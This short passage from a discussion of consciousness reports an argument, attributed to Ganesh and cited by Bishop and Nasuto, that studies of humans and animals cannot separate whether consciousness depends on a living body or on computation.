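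Bishop and Nasuto cite an argument by the researcher Ganesh that every system that people agree is conscious has both a living body and the supposedly relevant computation. Studying humans and other animals therefore cannot show which of the two consciousness requires.
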